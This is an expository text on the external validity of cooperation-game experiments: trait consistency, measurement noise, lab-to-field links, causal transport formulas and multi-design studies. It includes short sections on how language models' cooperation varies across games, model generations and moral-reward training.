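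Knowing whether the other player is an ally or an enemy helps a player judge how they are likely to behave, both in the experiment and outside it. Averaging across allies and enemies would give a cooperation rate for a partner who is neither. The results for each relationship should therefore stay separate, and a prediction for a new setting should start from the results for the relationship found there.

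The effect of a name like "Community Game" is a nuisance to a psychologist who wants to know how students behave in an unnamed dilemma, but a city choosing a name for a scheme in which residents share costs needs to know that effect. All residents would see the same name and could reasonably expect it to influence their neighbours. Their changed expectations would then be part of the situation, even though the payoffs had stayed the same.

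## Whether a player's behaviour is consistent from game to game

Most experiments on payoffs and names compare averages. Average cooperation can fall from one game to the next while the same people remain the most cooperative. It can also stay the same while the players' ranking changes. Suppose four people play two games ten times each, with a new stranger every time. The table shows how often each person cooperates in the first game and two possible results for the second.

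| Player | Game 1 | Game 2, result A | Game 2, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Jana | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Kofi | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Lena | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 5 |

In result A, average cooperation falls from 5 to 3, but Ivo is still the best partner. In result B, the average is unchanged, but anyone who chose Ivo because of Game 1 would have done better with Jana or Lena.

Researchers measure this kind of consistency with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Between Game 1 and result A it is 1, because everyone keeps their position exactly. Between Game 1 and result B it is 0, so a player's first score doesn't help predict whether their second will be above or below average. Subtracting the same amount from everyone's score doesn't change a correlation, so even a perfect one doesn't show how much people will cooperate in the new game. Measuring a correlation also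 requires the same people to play both games, whereas two separate groups are enough to compare averages.

### The case for a stable trait

Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand made the best-known case for a stable trait in *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (2014). Across thousands of decisions by more than 1,400 people, those who paid to benefit others in one cooperation game tended to do so in the rest. Decisions made an average of 124 days apart correlated about as strongly as decisions in different games. Cooperation did not correlate with willingness to punish people who break norms, so the trait seems to be narrower than a general concern for social rules. Later data on more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States also show that cooperation is stable across settings and over time.

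This is compatible with Dreber and colleagues' finding that giving in a dictator game mostly did not predict cooperation in repeated games, where even selfish people have a reason to cooperate.

Each person can also be quite inconsistent even when behaviour correlates across many people. Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2020), in *Cooperation in public goods games predicts behaviour in incentive-matched binary dilemmas*, had 114 people play games with the same payoffs in two formats. In the public-goods format, four players had 20 points each and could contribute any number to a pot, which grew by 40% before the players shared it equally. In the binary format, they could only cooperate, which had the same results as contributing 20 points, or defect, which had the same results as contributing 5.

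Suppose a player knows that the other three have each contributed all 20 of their points. If she also contributes 20, she gets a quarter of 112 points, or 28. If she contributes 5, she keeps 15 and gets a quarter of 91, for a total of 37.75. In the binary version, she again chooses between 28 and 37.75, knowing that the others have cooperated. If she contributes 20 in one format and defects in the other, a change in what she expects the others to do cannot be the reason.

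Clear reversals of this kind occurred in 28% of cases. With the payoffs just described, 53% of the 60 people who contributed all 20 points defected in the binary version, while only 13% of the 24 who contributed 5 or less cooperated in it. About 42% of these 84 people reversed their choice. If the two choices had been unrelated, about 56% would have done so, so the formats measured something in common, but not much. Leaving out the 37 participants who had failed a check or practice question lowered the overall rate only from 28% to 26%, so carelessness does not explain the reversals.

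People's full set of public-goods answers, one for each possible average contribution by the others, helped predict their binary choices. The prediction was no better when the payoffs matched than when they came from a different type of dilemma. Mullett and colleagues conclude that people are prosocial to a stable degree but use different strategies to express it in different tasks. But with only 114 participants, the study could have missed a moderate advantage of matching payoffs.

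The experiment also shows how a ranking can hide differences between people. Thirteen participants never contributed anything in the standard public-goods game, so they all ranked at the bottom. In another version, where contributing everything was the most profitable reply to generous partners, some of the thirteen contributed a great deal and others still gave little or nothing. The standard game had not distinguished people who wanted the most points from people who did not want to contribute at all.

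### How noise hides consistency

Some reversals may be due to chance. Suppose Jana's probability of cooperating is always 0.6 and Kofi's is always 0.4. If each plays once, there is only a 36% chance that their choices rank them correctly, with Jana cooperating and Kofi defecting (0.6 × 0.6). There is a 16% chance that the ranking is reversed (0.4 × 0.4) and a 48% chance that they make the same choice.

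The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation between people that reflects lasting differences and not noise. If the noise in two measures is unrelated, the correlation that researchers observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and half the variance in each of the two measures is noise, the observed correlation is 0.3. Averaging several comparable trials makes a measure more reliable because the lasting part of the player's behaviour is the same in every trial, while the noise partly cancels out. If one trial has reliability r, the average of k trials has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). For r = 1/3, averaging eight trials raises the reliability to 0.8.

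In *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to 178 psychology students in Belgium. Each student played eight one-shot versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public-goods game and a commons dilemma, in which players take from a shared pool, and learned nothing about the others' choices in between. The students also answered questions on twelve kinds of prosocial behaviour, including donations, commuting and environmental habits, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

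The next table gives the reliability of one trial, calculated from the reported reliability of all eight together. The last two columns give the correlation with the combined score.

| Game | Reliability, one trial | Reliability, eight trials | Correlation, one trial | Correlation, eight trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Public goods | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
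| Commons | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Averaging across trials helped most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a single trial can only sort people into cooperators and defectors. In the public-goods game each person chose an amount, so one trial already gave more information. Averaging made little difference in the commons dilemma because behaviour in that game was only weakly correlated with the questionnaire to begin with.

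Combining the outcomes also helped. A single Prisoner's Dilemma choice had an average correlation of 0.11 with a single type of prosocial behaviour. Using all eight choices raised this to 0.17, and combining the twelve outcomes as well raised it to 0.28. Noise explains only part of the remaining weakness. The formula implies that two perfectly reliable measures would correlate at about 0.28/√(0.80 × 0.81), or 0.35, where 0.81 is the reliability of the combined outcome.

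The eight Prisoner's Dilemmas are also a real example close to result A. Across them, g + ℓ, the gain from exploiting a cooperator plus the loss from being exploited, rose from 0.25 to 4. Average cooperation fell from 76% to 50%, but people who cooperated in one version still tended to cooperate in the others. Part of this consistency may come from people playing all eight in one sitting, where a passing mood or a wish to seem consistent could affect every choice.

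Averaging suits claims about a person's general tendency, but it is less suitable for predicting what they will do in one specific game because it treats any response to particular payoffs as noise. A player like Dora, who has a good reason to cooperate at some payoffs and defect at others, would look moderately cooperative.

### Behaviour outside the laboratory

What people say about their donations and habits may differ from what they do. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) therefore compared people's choices in games with behaviour the researchers could observe. They recruited 363 people in London for three sessions in one week. In the second session, participants played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public-goods games once each, in various roles. In an ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the proposed division, leaving both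 players with nothing. In a trust game, one player can send money, which is tripled before it reaches the other player, who decides how much to return.

As each participant left the third session with £30 in cash, the researchers staged one of five situations. A stranger asked for help carrying two boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research.

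Only one of 48 correlations between game decisions and behaviour in these situations was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three that chance alone would produce. The published version of the study has 40 correlations. According to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, only one of those was significant, and none were after a correction for the number of tests. Game decisions correlated slightly more strongly with answers to a questionnaire about past helping and giving, but no correlation exceeded 0.2.

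Participants were much more consistent within the laboratory. Two-thirds of the correlations between different game decisions were significant, and some exceeded 0.4. So the games did detect some differences between people that lasted at least an hour, but those differences did not noticeably affect how people treated a stranger with a box.

The null result is less conclusive than "one in 48" makes it seem. Each situation involved only 44 to 73 people, and with 50 people a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant. Of the people asked to carry the boxes, 88% agreed, which left few refusals to predict from behaviour in the games. Each person also faced only one situation, and a single donation or favour is as noisy a measure as a single round of a game.

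Earlier studies together suggest a weak relationship between behaviour in games and behaviour in the field. A 2019 meta-analysis by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found that 39.7% of published and unpublished correlations between the two were significant, with an average of 0.14, as reported in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023). The true average may be lower if researchers were less likely to report correlations near zero, or higher if noisy measures hid part of the relationship.

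It is also unclear which behaviour a game should predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals, which linked four common types of game to 46 different settings, from tipping to military action. With so many settings to choose from, a researcher can nearly always explain a correlation afterwards, or dismiss the lack of one by saying that the game was about something else.

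Wang and Navarro-Martinez took the opposite approach, choosing the setting first and making the game resemble it. About 100 students took part in each of three experiments. A few days after playing a dictator game, they passed a woman on campus who was collecting for a charity. Giving in the standard dictator game correlated at 0.21 with their donations. Making a charity the recipient did not raise the correlation. It rose to 0.58 when participants also had to earn the money first, and was 0.65 when they handed the money to a collector in person.

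By then the game was nearly identical to the situation it was used to predict. The high figure therefore shows that people behave consistently when similar requests recur, not that the game had become a better measure of generosity in general. None of the changes helped the game predict whether the same people looked up volunteering opportunities a few weeks later.

### Language models across games

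A language model can cooperate consistently in one game but erratically in another, so a developer who tests only the first could miss the instability. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout, answering without separate reasoning, cooperated in practically every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, whether the prompt contained no earlier rounds or up to 80 of them. In another of the study's four dilemmas, it cooperated 100% of the time with no history, 0.2% with one earlier round, 99.3% with three and 0% with five.

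In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso compares models more broadly, using 38 games that also cover trust, fairness, bargaining, coordination and competition. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. An index of trust showed a similar spread, from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that cooperation and trust are related at the extremes. But the two strongest patterns in behaviour across games explained only about 35% of the variation between models, so much of that variation was specific to particular games or measures.

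Affonso also reports that models that cooperated more in other games did not demand less in bargaining. When models bargained with each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the sum available. If this holds, a model's high cooperation rate would not indicate how much it would demand in bargaining.

Affonso's evidence that cooperation and bargaining demands are not linked is weak, however. The paper gives no correlation between the two measures. The models that cooperated about 70% of the time were among the nine that faced only programmed opponents, so they are missing from the results for models bargaining with each other. The paper reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% in a game where both players name a share and get nothing if the shares add up to more than the total, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Anthropic's models were also more cooperative,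 which hints at a link.

The split between the two groups of models also complicates the ranking by cooperation. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its more advanced models about 70%. But the Haiku models also played against other language models, some of which hardly ever cooperated, and a model that reciprocates cooperates less with such partners. The 30-point gap therefore reflects differences in opponents as well as in the models themselves.

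### From one model generation to the next

Comparisons between generations are cleaner where all the models faced the same set of opponents. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Part of that drop reflects a move from the Mini to the even smaller Nano line, but cooperation fell within each line too:

| Model line | Cooperation, oldest to newest |
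|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5) | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano (GPT-4.1, GPT-5) | 15.1%, 1.5% |
| Google Flash (Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3) | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o models cooperated much more than Google's Gemini 2.0 models, but two generations later the order was reversed. Cooperation did not fall in all of OpenAI's models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. However, GPT-5.4 faced only programmed opponents, so its figure is not directly comparable.

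Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini raises defection from about 50% to 94%, slightly less than double. Affonso warns that a company making this switch would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently", but this misreads the figures, in which cooperation is 33 times lower in GPT-5 Nano than in GPT-4o Mini. The practical warning still holds, because a partner that used to cooperate about half the time would now rarely do so.

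The stability of people's behaviour over 124 days is a poor guide to whether a model will behave the same way after an update, because the new version can have different training data and a different training process, even under the same product name. A cooperation rate therefore applies only to the version tested, and researchers need to measure it again for each new one.

### Training on one game

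Developers can also train a model to cooperate in one game and see whether its behaviour changes in others. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained a small language model on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with two kinds of moral reward. One penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and the other rewarded it for both players' total points. Some of the strategies it learned carried over to other games with two players and two options, and the training could also undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier.

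Such transfer shows that training can affect more than the game it uses, but the model may have learned a simpler rule than its trainers intended. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a reward for maximising the total score favours cooperating with a cooperator, because mutual cooperation produces 6 points in total and exploitation only 5. A reward for not exploiting cooperators favours the same choice. The two rewards would favour different choices in the "harsh" variant (T = 7), where exploiting a cooperator produces 7 points in total and mutual cooperation still produces 6. A model that had learned to maximise the total should then defect against a partner it expects to cooperate, while one that had learned not to exploit cooperators should continue to cooperate.

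## The assumptions needed to carry a result to another game

A researcher who wants to apply a published result to a new game without repeating the experiment there must assume that the two games have something in common. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that scientists usually list "threats", the things that could go wrong when a result is applied in a new setting, and seldom state the conditions under which it would still hold. They suspect this is partly because citing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption invites attacks on it. Their method starts from explicit assumptions and derives what follows.

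### Marking what differs

The method uses a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For experiments on repetition, a simple graph needs three variables:

- X is δ, the chance of another round.
- Y is whether a player cooperates in round 1.
- Z is the player's experience, counted as the number of supergames already completed.

X and Z each have an arrow to Y. Each variable has a mechanism, the process that determines its value from its causes in the graph and from background factors outside the graph.

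A selection diagram adds a node, S, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the original setting and the target. If the target group has a different mix of experience but is otherwise the same, the diagram is:

S → Z → Y ← X

The missing arrow from S to Y is the most important assumption. It means two players with the same experience who face the same δ are equally likely to cooperate, even if they are in different settings. If a very cautious researcher drew arrows from S to every variable, the two settings would have no mechanism in common, and the original experiment would not help predict the target.

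For this diagram, Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula gives the result in the target:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

P refers to the original setting and P* to the target, and do(x) means that an experimenter sets X to x. The researcher multiplies the cooperation rate at each level of experience in the original experiment by the share of the target group at that level, then adds up the results. They only have to find out how experienced the target group is, without running the game there.

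The formula is valid if, among players with the same z who face the same x, the setting makes no difference to y. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables that meets this condition "S-admissible". The variables in Z must also be determined before the treatment begins, so that the treatment cannot affect them.

### A half-experienced group

Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates for games with g = ℓ = 0.5, described earlier, give first-round cooperation at a low and a high δ for people in their first and fifteenth supergames. Suppose half the people in the target group are in their first supergame and half are in their fifteenth.

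| Players | Share of target group | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.895 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supergame | 50% | 49% | 62% | 14 points |
| Fifteenth supergame | 50% | 20% | 81% | 61 points |
| Target group | 100% | 34% | 71% | 37 points |

If only a quarter of the group were experienced, the predicted effect would be about 26 points. A researcher who didn't know the mix of experienced and inexperienced players could still say that the effect lies between 14 and 61 points, provided that experience is the only relevant difference.

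An experienced player in these data has played the same game, at the same δ, fourteen times before, so someone who has taken part in many one-shot experiments does not qualify. The experienced players' partners were also as experienced as they were. A player who knew that half the others in a session were beginners might expect less cooperation at δ = 0.895 and more at δ = 0.105. The prediction is therefore safer for a target in which beginners and experienced players take part in separate sessions.

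Predicting behaviour at the end of a session adds another complication. In the New York experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, groups played up to 77 supergames at δ = 0.5 but no more than 47 at δ = 0.75, presumably because shorter games take less time. Players' experience at the end of the session therefore depended on δ. Pearl and Bareinboim handle such cases by using separate weights for each treatment, replacing P*(z) with P*(z | do(x)).

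Reweighting can also go wrong if Z is only a proxy for the variable that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine researchers who want to apply the results of a Los Angeles medical trial to New York. Age affects how people respond to the treatment, but the researchers recorded only language skills, which differ between the cities. The same recorded data could arise because New Yorkers are older, in which case the Los Angeles result needs adjustment, or because they are the same age but acquire those skills earlier, in which case it doesn't.

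The same problem could arise in games if a laboratory recorded students' year of study instead of their experience. Final-year students may have played dozens of supergames at a university with a long-established laboratory, but they are all beginners at one whose laboratory opened last month. Reweighting the first university's results by year of study would predict a large effect of δ for final-year students at the second, even though they would probably respond like other beginners.

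### What one-shot data leave open

Reweighting changes the proportions of different kinds of player, but it cannot show how they would behave under a condition that none of them faced. In a one-shot game, δ is 0 for everyone, so no subgroup faced a likely next round, however finely a researcher divides the players by age, experience or generosity. The formula requires P(y | do(x), z) at, say, δ = 0.75, and the experiment contains no choices made at that value. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap.

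*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives a parallel from public health. Free bed nets reduce malaria only if people hang them over their beds, but in some places people have used them for fishing. Where nobody has received a net yet, a survey of existing behaviour cannot show how people would use them.

To predict repeated play from one-shot play, a researcher therefore needs a model of how choices depend on payoffs, beliefs and δ. Wilke and Humphreys (2019), in *Field Experiments, Theory, and External Validity*, recommend structural models of this kind for carrying results to new populations and treatments, and illustrate them with a simulated bargaining problem. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (2016) provides one such model for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It predicts first choices from the rules of the game, and later choices from the rules and the history of play. The accuracy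 of the prediction depends on the model, and several models may fit the available data equally well.

Suppose 20% of people cooperate in a one-shot game with the standard payoffs. Two models both explain this by assuming that 20% of people are like Dora, who cares enough about her partner to cooperate even when they play only once, and 80% are like Ann, who cares only about her own points. The models differ in what the Anns believe about a partner in a repeated game. In the hopeful model, they think there is a 40% chance that the partner plays Grim, and in the wary model, a 10% chance. In both, they think the partner will otherwise always defect.

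In the one-shot game, defecting earns Ann more whatever she believes, so both models predict 20% cooperation. More one-shot data would not help to choose between them. In the repeated game, Ann cooperates in round 1 if her belief is above p*, which gives these predictions:

| δ | p* | Hopeful model | Wary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 100% | 20% |
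| 0.9 | 0.06 | 100% | 100% |

The predictions differ by 80 points at δ = 0.75 and agree everywhere else in the table. A researcher who checked the hopeful model at δ = 0.6 and δ = 0.9 would find it correct both times but could still be badly wrong about δ = 0.75.

Real players vary more than this, and some make mistakes. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed doubt about the partner by telling participants that they were playing a computer program that used Grim. Payoffs were T = 120, R = 75 and P = 30, so the best plan was to cooperate throughout if δ was above 0.5 and to defect throughout if it was below. Everyone played 24 supergames, four at each of six values of δ.

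First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, a much stronger response than Dal Bó and Fréchette's data imply for games between people. This suggests that uncertainty about the partner usually weakens the response to δ, so a model that leaves out beliefs will probably predict badly. But part of the difference may arise because each participant faced all six values of δ and could compare them. In the experiment by Gächter and colleagues, temptation mattered only to people who saw several games.

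People still made mistakes when they knew their partner's strategy. They cooperated in 48% of first rounds, while the best plan would have produced 33%. About half of them also cooperated at least once after defecting in the same supergame, which can only lose points against Grim. Few people are likely to have cooperated at δ = 0.1 out of kindness to a computer program. Some of the cooperation in one-shot games between people may also be mistaken. If so, a model that attributed all of it to generosity would predict too many Doras in the repeated game.

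### People, treatments, outcomes and contexts

Experiments can differ in more than experience and δ. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, sort these differences into four dimensions and state what a researcher must assume about each to carry over the size of an effect. The table applies their scheme to games.

| Dimension | Example of a change | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
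| People | From students to online workers | After adjusting for recorded characteristics, taking part in the experiment is unrelated to how strongly a person responds |
| Treatments | From the name "Community Game" to "Teamwork Game" | Both versions of the treatment have the same average effect |
| Outcomes | From first-round cooperation to cooperation over all rounds | The treatment changes both outcomes by the same average amount |
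| Contexts | From one payoff matrix, matching rule or type of ending to another | The context affects choices only through features that the researcher has measured and can adjust for |

The same change can belong to different dimensions in different studies. Gächter and colleagues varied the payoffs to measure their effect, so payoffs were the treatment. In an experiment on the names of games, the payoffs are part of the context.

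Whether a difference concerns people or contexts depends on the data. Egami and Hartman describe an experiment on voter turnout in a district where one party is sure to win. The experiment provides no evidence about competitive districts, so competitiveness is part of the context. If it had covered a whole state with both kinds of district, a researcher could have reweighted the results for a state with a different mix. Experience is a characteristic of people in Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, but it would be part of the context in a study of beginners only. A new version of a language model raises the same difficulty, because tests of the old version include no choices by the new one.

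Adjusting the data afterwards is seldom enough for treatments and outcomes, so Egami and Hartman advise researchers to design experiments with both as close as possible to the target. Few researchers seem to plan that far ahead. Of the experimental studies published in the *American Political Science Review* from 2015 to 2019, 11% included a formal analysis of external validity in the main text, and none discussed the conditions under which a result would generalise.

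Carrying over an effect can require weaker assumptions than carrying over a level of cooperation. Egami and Hartman's assumption about people concerns only how strongly they respond, so it allows for a setting that raises or lowers cooperation by the same amount in both conditions. Such a setting violates Pearl and Bareinboim's condition, which applies to the levels themselves. Beginners in Roth and Murnighan's experiment roughly fit this case when compared with beginners in later experiments, because their cooperation levels differed but δ had a similar effect.

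Predicting only the direction of an effect is easier still. Egami and Hartman suggest testing several deliberately different versions and assuming that the effect in the target lies between the smallest and largest effects found. If all the effects found are positive, the target effect must be positive too.

Their statistical test shows how many of the versions have a positive effect. In their example, tests of three versions give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the true effect were zero. The researcher multiplies the smallest by three, the next by two and the largest by one, which gives 0.03 for an effect in at least one version, 0.08 for at least two and 0.06 for all three. The evidence for all three cannot be stronger than the evidence for at least two, so the researcher raises the last value to 0.08. At the usual threshold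 of 0.05, the data support a positive effect in at least one version, but not in two or more.

The assumption that the target game lies within the tested range can fail. For example, telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to be cooperative instead of selfish raised its cooperation on average at the larger payoff scales but lowered it at the two smallest. Tests at only the larger scales would not have revealed this reversal.

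### The case for scepticism

All these methods require knowing what differs between two settings, and sceptics doubt that researchers often do. Naar (2020), in *Gaming Anthropology*, reviewed experiments with economic games and concluded that their results do not reliably generalise across populations, groups of participants or ways of framing a game. She considers it an open question whether people behave in games as they do in daily life.

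Players may also understand a game differently from the researcher. Naar recalls that many Orma participants in Kenya treated an abstract public-goods game as a harambee, a local form of fundraising. Siberian fishers and herders interviewed by the anthropologist Drew Gerkey about such a game saw low contributions as a sign of need rather than selfishness. Such differences add an arrow directly from S to Y in a selection diagram, and reweighting by age or experience does not correct for them.

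Khosrowi objects more generally that two populations can differ in how common a characteristic is, in how much it matters, and in whether it works through the same causal path. Reweighting corrects only for how common it is. In the half-experienced group, experience adds about 48 points to the effect of δ. If it added only 20 points in the target, the overall effect would be 24 points instead of 37. Such a difference could easily arise, since groups with higher and lower intelligence-test scores learned to cooperate to different degrees in Proto's experiment. If players in the target never saw the results of their games, they could not learn about each other, and experience might add nothing.

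The researcher could rule this out by measuring the effect of δ among both beginners and experienced players in the target. But that would answer the original question directly and make the earlier experiment redundant. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle. To justify applying a result to a target, a researcher may need to know so much about the target that the result is no longer needed.

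One option is to look for partial evidence. The philosopher Daniel Steel suggests comparing only the late stages of a mechanism that any effect has to pass through. In a repeated game, beliefs about the partner might be one such stage, although habit and error could bypass it. Khosrowi doubts that ordinary statistical data can support this comparison where nobody has yet experienced the treatment, because the later stages will not have varied either. He suggests asking people instead. Villagers may be able to say that they would use a free net for fishing, and players could explain how they understand a game and what they expect of a partner. Their answers may be wrong, but they could reveal a major difference before the researcher relies on the old result.

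Pearl and Bareinboim defend the demands of their method by arguing that any causal conclusion from observational data requires similar judgements about what might have been left out. Even when a researcher's knowledge is incomplete, a diagram shows which missing facts matter and how much the conclusion depends on them. A researcher could, for example, report the predicted effect in the half-experienced group for several possible values of the extra response that comes with experience.

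Guala (2003), in *Experimental Localism and External Validity*, answers radical localism, his name for the extreme sceptical view that laboratory results apply elsewhere only where people recreate the laboratory. He attributes this view to the sociologist Bruno Latour. Guala agrees that recreating the laboratory is the safest way to carry over a result, but not that it is the only way. A worry about a specific difference in a specific target can be tested, unlike a vague worry that something might be different outside the laboratory.

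Guala's main example is preference reversal, in which people choose one lottery over another but then put a higher price on the one they rejected. Some economists doubted that this would happen in real markets, so experimenters added repeated choices, trading, and arbitrage, in which someone profits from a person's inconsistent prices. None of these eliminated the reversals alone, but repetition and arbitrage together nearly did. Guala points out that this result applies only to markets with those features. Most people buy or sell a house only once or twice, so they have little chance to learn from inconsistent choices.

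Checking differences one at a time can also miss their combined effect. In this example, separate tests of repetition and arbitrage might have suggested that preference reversals would survive in a market with both. Experience and a higher δ can likewise have a combined effect in a new Prisoner's Dilemma that neither has alone.

Guala's reply does not show that results carry over in general. Guala and Mittone (2005), in *Experiments in economics*, say that many experiments have no particular target and instead add to a "library of robust phenomena" for others to apply case by case. Naar similarly advises researchers to treat the link between games and daily life as an empirical question in each context. The evidence she reviews is a strong reason not to assume by default that a result carries over, but a weaker objection to a prediction that rests on stated assumptions, some of which the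 researcher has checked.

### A procedure for reusing a finding

A researcher who wants to reuse a result can proceed in this order:

1. Describe the target: its players, payoffs, δ and matching rule, what players know about the end, and the outcome of interest. Decide whether the prediction concerns a level, the size or direction of an effect, or a ranking. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, argues that treating the problem as one of a study's external validity encourages poor reasoning about evidence, which is a good reason to begin with the target.
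2. Calculate g, ℓ and, for an indefinitely repeated game, p* for both versions. If these and the other rules match, the incentives are the same, and the remaining doubt is whether the players react to the presentation.
3. List the other differences and draw a selection diagram. Include an arrow from S wherever a mechanism might differ, and write down a reason for every arrow left out.
4. Check for overlap. For each kind of player in the target, look for similar players in the original data who faced the same conditions.
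5. If there are enough such players and the diagram supports the transport formula, reweight the results. Repeat the calculation with other plausible mixes of players to see how much the answer changes.
6. If there is no overlap, write down a model that connects the two games, then look for a rival model that fits the original data equally well. Report both predictions.
7. If the predictions differ greatly in size, see whether they at least agree on the direction of the effect. Tests of several different versions can support a claim about direction, provided that their effects plausibly span the effect in the target.
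8. Run a small experiment where the rival models disagree most. For the hopeful and wary models, one session at δ = 0.75 would be worth more than ten at δ = 0.9. If no such test is possible, state which difference stands in the way and leave the prediction open.

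## Testing results across many games and designs

To use a transport formula, a researcher has to know which differences between two settings matter. Alternatively, they can run many versions of an experiment and measure how much the result varies. This costs more, but depends less on judgement about which differences are safe to ignore.

### Why a precise study can be a poor guide

Suppose giving a game a friendly name raises cooperation by an average of 10 percentage points across all reasonable designs, and the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −10 and 30 points, and the name lowers cooperation in about one design in six.

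Suppose a laboratory that knows none of this picks a design in which the true effect is 20 points. It recruits enough people to reduce the standard error, the typical error from chance, to 2 points. It finds an effect of 20 and reports a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 24. The interval is right for that design, but if a second laboratory picks another reasonable design, the chance that the true effect in that design lies between 16 and 24 is only about one in five.

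Adding participants to a single study would barely improve its estimate of the average effect across designs. The standard error of that estimate is √(σ² + τ²), where σ² is the variance due to chance within the study and τ² is the variance of the true effects between designs. Extra participants reduce only σ.

| Plan | σ for each design | Typical error about the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| One design | 2 | √(4 + 100) = 10.2 |
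| One design, four times the participants | 1 | √(1 + 100) = 10.0 |
| Ten designs that share the original participants | 6.3 | √((40 + 100)/10) = 3.7 |

Ten rough studies therefore give a much better estimate of the average than one precise study. But even if researchers knew the average exactly, they could predict only that the effect in the next design would probably be between −10 and 30. To make a narrower prediction, they would need to know which features of a design make the effect larger or smaller.

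Results can also vary with the participants and the statistical analysis. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, compared these sources of variation with study design, mostly in psychology. For effects measured in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, the median τ was 0.06 between populations and 0.23 between designs. This suggests that repeating a study with a new design is a harder test than repeating it with new people, but the figure for designs comes from only two papers.

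### One question, 45 experiments

One of those two papers is *Competition and moral behavior*, by Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023). They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly chose 50 of the 95 designs submitted, and 45 teams delivered working software. Huber and colleagues then randomly assigned 18,123 people to those 45 designs, about 400 to each, and within each design to a version with or without competition.

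The teams interpreted the question in very different ways. In one experiment, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and could lie. In the competitive version of that experiment, they earned a bonus for reporting more than someone else. In another experiment, people competed for a £10 prize in a task with sliders, then decided how much of 50p to give to charity. In a third, players received symbolic medals for performance and could then raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

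On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, with an effect of −0.086 in Cohen's d. Researchers typically call even 0.2 small. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the average effect. At the usual 5% threshold, seven designs showed a negative effect, two showed a positive one and 36 showed no clear effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve moral behaviour in about 30% of designs like these.

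*Competition and moral behavior* also calculates that, even with unlimited participants, a single team using one randomly chosen design would probably get a result anywhere between −0.415 and 0.246. Huber and colleagues conclude that a single design reveals little about such a broad question and recommend pooling many designs.

The causes of the spread are mostly unknown. The teams rated the quality of each other's designs, but the ratings did not predict the results. Three features that the organisers coded afterwards, such as whether the experiment measured cheating or donations, explained only 6.4% of the variation between designs. Some of the spread may come from uneven dropout. In four designs, the share of people who dropped out differed between the competitive and control versions, and this accounted for about 17% of the variation.

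The breadth of the question may also have contributed to the variation in results, since competition could easily affect lying and charitable giving differently. A narrower question, such as whether competition reduces cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, might produce less variation. Huber and colleagues reply that earlier studies had drawn equally broad conclusions from a single design. Their evidence counts strongly against drawing such broad conclusions from one design, but less strongly against a claim about one type of game.

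### The same games with different people

Bader, Baumeister and colleagues (2021), in *On the Transportability of Laboratory Results*, kept the games similar and changed the people and the setting. In four studies of fairness, trust and reciprocity, they compared students from different places, laboratory and online participants, students and the wider population, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

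How often people behaved in a given way varied between samples, most clearly between students and the wider population. The exact size of the differences between games also varied, but their direction was very stable. Neither playing online nor the degree of anonymity seemed to bias the results.

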